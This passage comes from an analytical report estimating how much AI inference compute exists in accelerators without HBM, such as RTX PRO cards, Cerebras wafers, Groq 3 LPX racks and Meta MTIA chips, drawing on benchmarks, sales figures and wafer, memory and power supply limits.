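The RTX PRO looks inexpensive for its performance next to the H100, but the B200 offers slightly more bandwidth and arithmetic per dollar. Buyers also have to pay for the rest of the server. Jiang and colleagues use a price of $28,137 per card for a complete RTX PRO server, more than three times the $8,565 price of the card alone. Yang and Armour used second-hand listings and estimated that matching one RTX PRO's throughput takes roughly $24,000–34,000 of hardware across the platforms they compared. At those prices, no type of memory has a large cost advantage, whereas at the card price alone the RTX PRO would cost about a third as much as the alternatives.

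MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard benchmark, provides limited evidence about these chips. In version 6.0, published in April 2026, QCT entered a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* lists another RTX PRO system from Lenovo. Red Hat used the L40S for speech recognition, which says little about how well the card runs a large language model. Companies run the tests on their own systems and choose which ones to enter. AMD, Intel and Nvidia focused on different models and markets in this round, as The Decoder describes, so the results do not form a single ranking. Gaming cards get even less coverage because MLPerf mostly covers data-centre chips (*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

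All these tests measure inference. Training involves much more traffic between chips, so the 0.5 H100e figure is unreliable for estimating how much training a large group of RTX PRO cards could do.

### A desktop chip with phone memory

Yang and Armour also tested an LPDDR chip, the GB10 in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. Measured at the GPU alone, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO for the same work. But that comparison counts the RTX PRO's memory and not the GB10's. When they measured the whole GB10 package, including its memory and CPU cores, it used 1.03 times as much energy as the RTX PRO, so the apparent 39% saving disappeared.

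The GB10 is also slow. The whole package drew only about 83 watts, which implies that it ran at about a sixth of the RTX PRO's speed and at most a tenth of the GH200's. Intel's D-Series and Qualcomm's AI200 should be much faster, so a result for a small desktop chip is a poor guide to how LPDDR cards will perform in data centres.

### The first outside test of Groq 3

SRAM machines have produced the most striking speed figures. In August 2026, NVIDIA published a test of its Groq 3 LPX rack by Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models and the services that run them. The rack ran Google's Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion parameters, and produced a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. At that speed, a 5,000-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds.

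Artificial Analysis took the measurements, but Nvidia supplied the system and says the system ran in Nvidia's own data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the service was private, not yet released and accessed through Google Cloud. Artificial Analysis sent it 50 requests, one at a time. The next-fastest public service produced 870 tokens per second, but it was also serving other customers on the same hardware during the test. The fourfold gap therefore reflects differences in load as well as in chips.

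The rack was just as fast with a short context of 10,000 tokens, at 3,382 tokens per second. This consistency is an advantage over GPUs, which usually slow down as the context grows. It also fits the view that delays, not bandwidth, limit SRAM machines. With 8-bit weights, the rack's 40,000 TB/s of bandwidth would in theory allow about 1.3 million tokens per second, nearly 400 times the measured speed.

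In Nvidia's own tests, the same model ran faster, reaching a median of 4,767 tokens per second on a set of coding questions and 10,996 in an on-stage demonstration. Predictable text such as code is often faster to generate because a small draft model can predict more of it correctly. But Nvidia chose the task and settings, so these figures are weaker evidence than the outside test.

The result can't be converted into an equivalent number of H100s, because the test served only one user. LPX has the arithmetic throughput of 159 H100s, but one H100 could in theory match its 3,431 tokens per second by serving 32 users at about 107 tokens per second each, ignoring caches and delays. LPX's total would also rise with more users, but the test did not measure by how much. The test also used a model small enough to fit in one rack, which avoids the delays of spreading a larger model over several racks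 or sharing it with Rubin GPUs.

### Is fast output worth the lost throughput?

Xie and colleagues argue that SRAM machines trade total throughput per chip, per watt and per dollar for speed. Their main evidence is that GB300 racks hold far more fast memory than Cerebras systems of the same price. This difference matters more for long contexts. In May 2026, Cerebras' public services accepted at most 128,000 tokens, and almost half the coding requests that Xie and colleagues recorded were longer.

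AgentX measurements give some evidence that more memory helps, though only among HBM chips. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and otherwise performs similarly in this test. With 384 agent sessions running at once, a B300 server already had 91% of the text it needed in HBM. A B200 server with about half as many sessions had only 73%, and had to fetch or recompute the rest. An SRAM machine has much less room to store this text, so it would have to rely on slower memory even more.

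One counterargument is that total tokens are the wrong measure if customers will pay more for fast ones. Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that originally ran 2.5 times as fast as the standard version. Xie and colleagues say that 80% of their firm's AI spending in April 2026 went to this mode, and that many of its engineers refused to switch to a newer model because it lacked a fast mode. The firm kept paying even though the fast mode's speed had fallen to about 70 tokens per second, compared with 40 for the standard version.

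This is good evidence that some customers value speed, but SemiAnalysis is one firm with heavy coding use and a large budget. The speeds are also well within the range InferenceX measures on GPUs. An operator can offer 70 or 100 tokens per second by putting fewer users on each GPU, without needing SRAM-based chips.

A machine produces fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster, so the operator earns the same only if the price per token rises by the same factor. In the InferenceX example, users would have to pay 30 times as much per token for output ten times as fast. SRAM machines are worth buying if they are cheaper than GPUs at speeds of several hundred or several thousand tokens per second, where GPUs waste most of their capacity, even if they can't match a GPU's throughput at 25 tokens per second.

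GPUs have been getting better at those speeds too. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculated that H100s could run Llama 3 70B at no more than 152 tokens per second for one user, with 24 GPUs working together. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that runs the whole decode process as one continuous task, which avoids most launch delays. On eight B200s, it ran GLM-5, a sparse model with 744 billion parameters, at 340 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 494 with 1,000-token prompts. The best results from ordinary software were 181 and 256, even with the newer GB300 racks and 4-bit weights.

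TileRT gives up throughput for this speed, using all eight GPUs to serve one request at a time. It also supports only a few models, because its developers have to adapt it to each new design. But the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it to sell faster versions of their models on GPUs, which they can return to ordinary work if demand for speed falls.

SemiAnalysis concedes that no software can raise the bandwidth of HBM, and says Cerebras runs dense 70-billion-parameter models faster than any eight-GPU server could. SRAM machines have little competition at thousands of tokens per second per user. Between about 200 and 500 tokens per second, GPUs with better software are now a serious alternative, and which is cheaper may depend on how many users the SRAM machine can serve at the same speed.

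To settle the dispute, a tester would have to fix the model, context length and speed per user, then load each machine with as many users as it can serve at that speed. The tester could then compare tokens per dollar and per watt. The published LPX test gives neither figure, and the comparison between Cerebras and GB300 racks uses memory and estimated prices, not measured output.

Artificial Analysis' AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which counts how many coding agents a system can serve at a required speed, could supply part of the answer. According to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it reports throughput per megawatt, per accelerator and per dollar of hourly rental, using power measured under load. Nvidia's Blackwell systems led in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The power figure covers the GPU die and its HBM, but for an SRAM machine the tester would also have to decide whether to count the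 DDR5, the helper chips and any GPUs that handle attention. That choice could change the ranking as much as it did for the GB10.

Nvidia projects that pairing LPX with Rubin racks could bring in ten times as much revenue per watt. But it bases this projection on estimated prices that rise with speed, so it assumes the premium for speed that is in dispute.

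## Sales and shipment records: how much of this compute exists

Estimating how much HBM-free compute exists requires knowing how many chips companies have bought as well as how much work each chip does, which benchmarks measure. Chip makers rarely publish sales numbers, and the best public count of AI chips covers almost none of the HBM-free ones. Most of the figures therefore come from revenue, assumed prices and a few remarks by executives.

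### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many chips the largest designers have delivered and converts them to H100e using dense 8-bit arithmetic rates. By this count, the designers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million.

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI uses remarks from earnings calls to split revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. The results are reasonably close to Nvidia's figures. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

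Estimates for other designers can be further off. Epoch AI first put Amazon's Trainium2 total at 2.5 million chips, but Amazon later disclosed about 1.4 million. Since one Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100, the correction removed more than 700,000 H100e. A counting error for one HBM chip model can therefore represent as much compute as a whole family of HBM-free accelerators.

The total of 20 million also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of that year, or 65.5% of the total for the designers in Voronoi's *Ranked*, so together those designers shipped about 4.5 million. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the annual rate Li found for 8-bit compute, it would reach about 50 million by the end of the year.

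### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It does not track Cerebras, Groq, Meta, Microsoft, Intel or SambaNova, and thinks that all the designers it omits together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. That would be at most 2 million H100e.

Several of the omitted designers use HBM, so this limit is not an estimate of HBM-free compute. Intel, for example, told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. Each has HBM and, on paper, about as much compute as an H100, so the target alone equaled about 1% of the world's stock. Intel probably missed the target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's newest MTIA chips also use HBM.

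The evidence for the 10% limit is also weaker for HBM-free chips than for others. Epoch AI bases the limit partly on the supply of HBM and CoWoS, which can't be used to detect chips that use neither. It also relies on fairly brief research on individual companies and on the argument that people in the industry would have heard of any other designer as large as AMD's AI business. That argument is persuasive for one large company, but less so for many small ones.

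The 10% limit does not cover Nvidia's graphics-memory cards because Nvidia is a tracked designer. The L40 is a server card launched around the same time as the H100, and Epoch AI rounds its sales down to zero. Little information exists about those sales, but one analyst forecast $2–3 billion for 2023. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue was $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that covers most of 2023.

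Epoch AI's model assigns all of Nvidia's computing revenue to flagship chips, so it counts L40 sales as extra H100s. At the 2023 H100 price of about $30,700, L40 sales of $2.5 billion would count as 81,000 H100s. If all those sales were of the L40S, a faster version priced at $7,500, they would amount to about 333,000 cards, or 123,000 H100e. The model would then miss only about 42,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the stock.

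The effect is even smaller for the RTX PRO 6000. At $8,565 per card, $3 billion buys about 350,000 cards, or 175,000 H100e. If Epoch AI's method assigned the same money to B300s at about $43,000 each, it would count 70,000 chips with almost exactly the same amount of compute. The world total would be right, but the model would record the cards' compute as compute with HBM.

### Graphics-memory cards in servers

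Nvidia does not publish sales of its RTX PRO server cards. Since early 2026, it has divided its data-centre revenue into sales to the largest cloud companies and sales to everyone else, and both categories include flagship chips and other products. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said RTX PRO servers were "poised to become a multibillion-dollar product line", CIO Dive reported. Early customers included Disney, Hyundai and SAP.

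Kress was describing possible future sales, and "multibillion" could mean $2 billion or $9 billion. Sales of $1–6 billion by late 2026 seem reasonable, with $3 billion as the central estimate. Even $6 billion would be about 1.6% of the $385 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in over the five quarters to October 2026, so the cards could sell very well without a noticeable effect on the company's accounts.

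The estimated number of cards depends on the price per card as well as the sales figure. Jiang and colleagues assume that a complete server costs $28,137 per card. At that price, $3 billion in sales would amount to only 107,000 cards, if the multibillion-dollar sales figure included the full price of each server. But other companies build most of these servers, and Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from selling them the cards. The price of the card alone is therefore a better basis for the estimate, though large buyers may get a discount.

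For the L40S and other older cards, the analyst's forecast for 2023 gives a low estimate of $2 billion. If sales continued at about $2.5 billion for a second year, the total would be $5 billion. A high estimate of $10 billion allows for later sales and for smaller cards such as the L4. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that L40 sales came close to $20 billion. It considered that figure because its estimate of Hopper revenue was $26 billion higher than Huang's.

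### Cerebras

Cerebras is the easiest maker of HBM-free accelerators to study because it went public in May 2026 and now publishes accounts. Its revenue in 2025 was $510 million, of which $358 million came from selling hardware and the rest from cloud and other services.

Cerebras's business has since moved towards the cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, hardware sales fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services rose to $141.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cerebras keeps the machines it rents out, so falling hardware sales don't mean it is installing fewer wafers.

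Cerebras expects "core" revenue of $940–960 million for 2026. Core revenue excludes money that Cerebras only passes through, and it is calculated before the deductions that accounting rules require for the warrants (rights to buy shares) that Cerebras gives large customers (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). In the third quarter, core revenue was $230.9 million and ordinary revenue was $210.8 million.

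An analyst has to assume a price to convert these figures into a number of machines. Xie and colleagues estimated that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Epoch AI cites rack prices from $3 million, an HSBC estimate, to $4 million, the top of the range Apple reportedly paid. At those prices, a CS-3 would cost about $0.6 million to $0.8 million. Smaller customers may pay considerably more, so $1 million is a reasonable middle value and $2 million a high one.

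The number of systems is then roughly:

systems = hardware revenue ÷ price + yearly cloud revenue ÷ yearly rent

If hardware makes up a third of Cerebras's revenue for the whole of 2026, as it did in the third quarter, the company will have sold about $675 million of hardware over two years. Its cloud revenue is running at about $570 million a year. If a system sells for $1 million and rents for half that per year, customers would have bought about 675 systems and Cerebras would be renting out about 1,140.

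Those 1,800 systems would use about 45 megawatts and provide 14,000 H100e at 8 bits. The total would be 7,000 H100e if each system sold for $2 million, or 24,000 if each sold for $0.6 million. The estimate leaves out machines sold before 2025 and any that Cerebras has installed but not yet rented out. Even if it is too low by half, Cerebras owns or has sold about 0.1% of the world's AI compute by this measure.

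Cerebras's order book is far larger than its sales. In the prospectus for its share offering, Cerebras valued a contract with OpenAI at more than $20 billion and said OpenAI would deploy 750 megawatts of its machines. At the end of September 2026, Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and Wheatley reports that a significant portion was for OpenAI. Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. That is more than 15 times the power the estimated 1,800 systems use, so nearly all of this compute still has to be built.

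### Groq's older chips and the LPX rack

Groq told investors that it expected $500 million in revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is a forecast rather than a sales record, and some of the revenue would have come from cloud services instead of hardware. If all of it had come from chips sold at $10,000 each, Groq would have sold 50,000 chips. All of them would have been its first design, which provides about 0.38 H100e per chip, so they would have added about 19,000 H100e. The total would be about 38,000 H100e at $5,000 per chip and 9,500 H100e at $20,000.

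Far more Groq 3 chips may be coming, but forecasts for 2026 differ by more than a factor of ten. In March, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected Nvidia to ship 300 to 500 LPX racks in 2026 and many more in 2027, according to GMT8 Press' *Guo Mingqi* (2026). At 256 chips per rack, the 2026 shipments would contain about 77,000 to 128,000 chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* later cited supply-chain reports of 1.5 million chips in 2026, enough for almost 5,900 racks.

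Wafer orders provide a rough check on chip counts. TrendForce's *Samsung Groq Orders May Jump ~70% to 15K Wafers* (2026) relayed a Korean report that Groq had raised its order at Samsung from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000. A wafer fits about 60 dies the size of the H100's. If Groq 3 is a similar size, 15,000 wafers would provide at most 900,000 dies, including defective ones. Making 1.5 million chips would require a much smaller die or a larger order.

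The sources also disagree on timing. DIGITIMES describes the 15,000 wafers as an order for 2025, while TrendForce places the increase in 2026. Both say the 2025 chips were mainly samples for testing, so very few could have been serving customers by the end of that year.

LPX entered full production only in late August 2026. In *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 quotes an Nvidia director as saying that the racks at Nebius, the first adopter, would start running later that year. Packaging, assembly and installation take months, so Kuo's range is a better guide to how much LPX compute exists now. His upper figure of 500 racks would provide about 80,000 H100e.

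Nvidia has not published a number of racks, and in May it described SRAM-based accelerators as niche, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* (2026). But a niche product for Nvidia could still be large next to other HBM-free chips. A business worth 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would have taken in more than $1 billion, five times as much as all of Cerebras.

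### Meta's MTIA chips

In March 2026, Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most of them belong to the first two generations, since Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300. Those older chips use LPDDR instead of HBM.

One MTIA 2i equals about 0.18 H100e. Taken literally, Meta's phrase covers 200,000 to 900,000 chips, or 36,000 to 160,000 H100e if all were MTIA 2i. First-generation chips are slower, so any included in the count would lower the H100e totals.

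Meta's payments to Broadcom, which helps make the chips, suggest that the lower half of the range is more likely. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That would buy about 366,000 chips at $2,700 each, Epoch AI's estimate of what Google paid for its small v5e. Some of the money may have gone to other Broadcom products, but Meta also bought MTIA chips in other years. A middle estimate of 400,000 chips gives 72,000 H100e.

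These chips count as AI compute, but Meta built them for recommendation models, so an estimate of how many chatbot users the world's hardware can serve should probably leave them out.

### The total for data centres

The figures below are for the end of 2026:

| Family | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S and other older cards | 100,000 | 250,000 | 490,000 | Sales of $2, $5 or $10 billion at $7,500 per card, 0.37 H100e each |
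| RTX PRO server cards | 58,000 | 175,000 | 350,000 | Sales of $1, $3 or $6 billion at $8,565 per card, 0.5 H100e each |
| Cerebras | 7,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | $2, $1 or $0.6 million per system, 8 H100e each |
| Groq's first chip | 9,000 | 19,000 | 38,000 | $500 million at $20,000, $10,000 or $5,000 per chip, 0.38 H100e each |
| Groq 3 LPX | 48,000 | 80,000 | 930,000 | 300 racks, 500 racks or 1.5 million chips, 159 H100e per rack |
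| MTIA 1 and 2i | 36,000 | 72,000 | 160,000 | 200,000, 400,000 or 900,000 chips, 0.18 H100e each |
| Total | about 260,000 | about 610,000 | about 2 million | |

The middle total is about 1.2% of a world stock of 50 million H100e, and the low and high totals are 0.5% and 4%. At their late-2025 rate, the designers that Epoch AI tracks would ship the middle total in about 12 days.

Intel's D-Series and Qualcomm's AI200 add almost nothing yet because customers have only samples or evaluation systems. The table also leaves out most Chinese designers, as well as smaller companies such as d-Matrix and Tenstorrent, which publish too little to support an estimate. The compute from these omitted companies would have to be unexpectedly large to change the overall result.

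The report of 1.5 million Groq chips accounts for almost half of the high total. If we assume 500 LPX racks instead, it falls to about 1.1 million H100e, or 2% of the stock. The highest values are also unlikely to be right for every chip family at once.

Graphics-memory cards make up about 70% of the middle estimate, although companies such as Groq and Cerebras get much more attention. The figure for the cards also has the largest uncertainty in dollars, because it depends on one analyst's 2023 forecast and one remark by Kress. A sales figure from Nvidia for the L40S and RTX PRO would improve the overall estimate more than precise accounts from every SRAM company.

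Because the cards have slow links, the 425,000 H100e in the middle estimate would do less useful work on very large models than 425,000 actual H100s.

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards are another matter, because Nvidia sells tens of millions of them and each one can run AI models. Epoch AI leaves them out since Nvidia doesn't sell them for data centres. An estimate of their compute multiplies the number of cards by their average arithmetic rate:

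H100e = cards sold × average rate ÷ H100 rate

Nvidia reports revenue from these cards but not how many it sells. Its gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. At that pace, Nvidia would make about $17 billion a year from gaming, which is about 43 million cards if it receives an average of $400 for each, counting laptop chips as cards.

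The RTX 5090 can perform about 840 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but most buyers choose much cheaper and slower cards. If the average card performed 200 trillion, it would equal about 0.1 H100e, and a year's sales would total 4.3 million H100e. Epoch AI counted more than 10 million H100e for data-centre chips in 2025. The total for these cards would be 2.9 million at $600 per card and 5.7 million at $300.

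These numbers are rough, and they are hard to update because Nvidia now reports gaming as part of a wider category, Edge Computing, which also includes workstations and chips for cars. Sales outside data centres had reached about $8.2 billion by the quarter to October 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), but gaming did not necessarily grow at the same rate. In the quarter to January 2026, gaming revenue grew 13% from a year earlier, while revenue from professional graphics grew 154% because of the DGX Spark desktop computer (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia results for fourth-quarter and Fiscal 2026*).

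Gaming cards have several times the theoretical arithmetic capacity of all the HBM-free accelerators in data centres, but very little of it is available to companies that serve AI models. Most of the cards are in home computers, one to a machine, and spend much of the day switched off or running games. Many have 8 to 16 GB of memory, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need 35 GB even at 4 bits each.

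Joining cards in different homes does not solve this. If two cards split every layer of Llama 3 70B, they have to combine results 160 times per token. With an internet delay of 20 milliseconds per exchange, one token would take at least 3.2 seconds. Giving each card whole layers would require far fewer exchanges, but the data for each token would still cross the internet several times, and any owner could switch off a card halfway through an answer.

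Gaming cards can run small models well for their owners, and some operators put them in servers even though the licence forbids most data-centre use. Nobody publishes how many cards are used this way. If 1% of a year's cards ended up in data centres, they would add about 43,000 H100e, which is within the uncertainty of the estimate for the RTX PRO alone.

### How the measure decides the share

The shares so far all use H100e, which counts only arithmetic. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras shows how much the choice of measure matters. Each CS-3 wafer uses about 25 kilowatts, so the contract's 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 wafers, excluding OpenAI's options to expand later. The actual number would be lower because the memory servers and cooling also need electricity.

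For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a total of about 70 million TB/s of HBM bandwidth, with a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million. It gives no such total for HBM capacity, but the designers' spending in 2025 would have bought between 1.75 and 3.5 billion gigabytes.

| Measure | 30,000 Cerebras wafers | Chips with HBM | Wafers as a share of the HBM total |
|---|---|---|---|
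| Arithmetic at 8 bits | 240,000 H100e | 20 million H100e | 1.2% |
| Arithmetic at 16 bits | 470,000 H100e | 20 million H100e | 2.4% |
| Memory capacity | 1.3 million GB | 1.75–3.5 billion GB (2025 only) | 0.04–0.08% |
| Memory bandwidth | 630 million TB/s | 70 million TB/s | 900% |

The same wafers have less than a thousandth of the stock's memory capacity but nine times its bandwidth. At Cerebras' advertised sparse rate, the contract would amount to 3.8 million H100e at 16 bits, or 19% of the stock.

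None of these percentages measures the wafers' share of useful work. The bandwidth figure greatly overstates what the wafers can do, and the 8-bit arithmetic figure understates their speed advantage. The capacity figure is the best guide to how many long conversations they can keep in memory at once.

The newer CS-4 doesn't change the comparison much. Its racks use 125 to 135 kilowatts for three wafers, so the contract could power about 16,700 to 18,000 wafers. Each wafer is twice as fast as before, which would bring the totals to about 260,000 to 280,000 H100e and 720 to 770 million TB/s. Total memory capacity would fall by about 40%, because there would be fewer wafers and each still holds 44 GB.

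The lead in bandwidth will also shrink while Cerebras builds the machines. Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of HBM chips has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. If that continued for one more year, the world's HBM chips would have around 300 million TB/s, and the machines in the full contract would have about twice as much. The 1,800 Cerebras systems estimated for 2026 have about 38 million TB/s, roughly an eighth of the HBM total.

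Other HBM-free chips differ from one another just as sharply. Using the middle estimates, and leaving out Groq's first chip, their memory and bandwidth come to:

| Family | Memory (million GB) | Bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| L40S and other older cards | 32 | 0.6 |
| RTX PRO server cards | 34 | 0.6 |
| MTIA 1 and 2i | 51 | 0.1 |
| Cerebras (SRAM only) | 0.08 | 38 |
| Groq 3 LPX (SRAM only) | 0.06 | 20 |

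The cards and MTIA chips have 99.9% of the memory, while the SRAM machines have about 98% of the bandwidth. Adding up the columns would be misleading, because no chip has the capacity of the first group and the speed of the second. For example, an operator can't use the spare memory on an L40S to hold a model that runs at the speed of a Cerebras wafer.

Counting simultaneous requests avoids some of these problems. Xie and colleagues estimate that about 40 wafers could serve 256 requests at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By that estimate, 30,000 wafers could run 750 copies of the model and serve 192,000 requests at once. The figure would be different for another model or a longer context, but unlike a total in TB/s, it describes something a customer could buy.

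## Supply records: what limits these chips instead

A shortage of HBM or CoWoS doesn't directly limit an accelerator that uses neither, but the chip still needs a logic die, some other kind of memory and a powered slot in a data centre. These give a replacement for the usual input bound:

N ≤ min( W × d × y, M ÷ m, P ÷ p )

W is the number of logic wafers a designer can get, d is the number of dies per wafer, and y is the share of dies that work. M is the supply of the memory the chip uses, and m is the amount on each accelerator. P is the data-centre power available, and p is the power each accelerator needs.

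Nobody knows how many wafers each designer could get, so the estimates below start from 1% of the yearly supply of 3–5 nm wafers. Epoch AI counts 3.2–3.5 million of these wafers a year, so 1% is about 33,000.

### Cerebras needs few wafers

Cerebras makes one processor from each wafer, and nearly all the processors work. Its contract with OpenAI covers at most 30,000 wafers, which Cerebras will deliver over several years. That total is less than 1% of one year's supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the middle price of a 5 nm wafer at $17,500. At that price, 30,000 wafers would cost about $525 million, less than 3% of the contract's value.

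Data-centre space is a much tighter limit, and Cerebras named it as its main constraint in November 2026. The 700 megawatts it has secured for the end of 2027 could power at most 28,000 CS-3 wafers, or about 16,000 of the faster wafers in the CS-4. Those 16,000 are half a per cent of a year's wafer supply.

### Graphics cards need dies and GDDR7

A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a round wafer:

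d ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

A is the area of one die and r is the usable radius of the wafer. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*. It can reasonably represent other large GPU dies. With a usable radius of 147 millimetres, the formula gives 83 − 23, or about 60 dies.

33,000 wafers provide 1 to 1.7 million good dies if 50–85% of the dies work. RTX PRO 6000 cards made from those dies would provide 500,000 to 840,000 H100e, about three to five times the middle estimate for all RTX PRO server cards sold so far.

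At 96 GB each, the cards would need 95–160 million GB of GDDR7. Nvidia's gaming business already uses more graphics memory than that, 340–690 million GB a year if it sells 43 million gaming cards and laptop chips annually with 8 to 16 GB each. The server cards would therefore need an additional one-seventh to one-half of that amount.

If memory is short, Nvidia has a good reason to divert it from gaming cards to the RTX PRO, which sells for about $89 per gigabyte of memory. A gaming card that brings Nvidia $400 earns $25 per gigabyte if it has 16 GB, or $50 if it has 8 GB. Many gaming cards still use the older GDDR6, so Nvidia couldn't redirect all of their memory, but the factories that make GDDR6 can eventually make GDDR7.

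### Phone-memory cards need a lot of DRAM

Intel and Qualcomm haven't said which logic process their LPDDR cards use, so only memory supply can be used to bound how many could be made. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a Commercial Times report forecasting that the world could make 40 exabytes (40 billion GB) of DRAM in 2026. One per cent of that would be enough for 2.5 million of Intel's 160 GB cards, which together would provide 1.6 million H100e of compute, or for about 520,000 of Qualcomm's 768 GB cards. The same amount of memory would supply 50 million phones with 8 GB each.

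Power is again a serious limit. Qualcomm's rack uses 140 kilowatts for 56 cards, or 2.5 kilowatts per card, so 520,000 cards would need 1.3 gigawatts. Humain's 200-megawatt commitment would power about 80,000 cards.

### How much room TSMC has left

These bounds treat 1% of the world's wafers as available, but other customers already use those wafers. In 2025, Epoch AI could reasonably call logic a soft constraint, but by January 2026 TSMC's managers were telling investors that its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

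Supply is tightest on the 3 nm lines. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports that TSMC had raised capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter and still couldn't fill its orders. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 works out to about 133,000 a month, so output may have grown by 20–30% in half a year. TSMC is adding 3 nm factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, but the first won't start production until 2027.

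Cerebras's chips and Nvidia's graphics cards have a different supply problem because they use the 5 nm family. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. This already seems to have affected TSMC's revenue. The 5 nm family made up 33% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 28% in the third, according to the call transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*, while TSMC's total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 5 nm revenue fell by about 1% while 3 nm revenue rose by 28%.

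Weak phone sales might free some wafers. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes a sharp fall in phone processor shipments, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter shipments at 255 million phones. But TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% from the second quarter to the third, partly because new phones usually launch in the autumn. In January, TSMC said that buyers of expensive phones were less sensitive to memory prices. Cheap phones often use older processes, so a slump in their sales frees few 3 nm or 5 nm wafers.

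HBM-free designers could easily outbid phone makers for wafers. With 30 to 51 working dies per wafer, the silicon in an RTX PRO costs about $340 to $580, so doubling the wafer price would add at most 7% to the price of an $8,565 card. Getting an allocation is harder, because TSMC plans its capacity with large customers years ahead. Nvidia is one of them, so unlike a startup, it could expand a large existing order or move dies from its gaming cards. Its flagship AI chips took 7.4% of the advanced wafers in 2025, and another 1% for graphics cards would add about a seventh to that amount.

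Nvidia therefore looks able to get an extra 33,000 wafers a year, and Cerebras needs fewer than that. Any company would struggle to get an extra 330,000 a year before the new factories open.

### Groq shares a production line with HBM

Nvidia's Groq 3 avoids TSMC's shortage because Samsung makes it, but Samsung's 4 nm line is also full. *Samsung pitches 5nm as HBM4, Nvidia orders push 4nm lines* (Wang, 2026) reports that the line should stay fully booked through 2027 and that Samsung is offering customers its 5 nm process instead.

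The other big product on the line is the base die for HBM4, a logic chip that sits under each stack of memory and controls it. Samsung makes these dies on the same 4 nm process as Groq 3. *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026) reports that they took 50–60% of the line's capacity in August 2026. A chip without HBM can therefore still compete with HBM for factory space.

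A wafer of base dies supports far more arithmetic than a wafer of Groq chips. Epoch AI uses a footprint of about 11 millimetres on each side for an HBM stack. If a base die is that size, roughly 500 fit on a wafer. A Rubin GPU needs eight, so the wafer would supply about 60 GPUs with a combined 550 H100e. A wafer of Groq chips the size of an H100 would hold about 60 chips, with a combined 37 H100e. Both estimates ignore defects.

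That comparison matters only if base dies limit Rubin production. The DRAM layers above them or CoWoS capacity may run short first, and Nvidia can buy HBM from suppliers other than Samsung. But Patel and colleagues' conclusion that Groq production displaces none of Nvidia's other chips is less certain now that the line is full.

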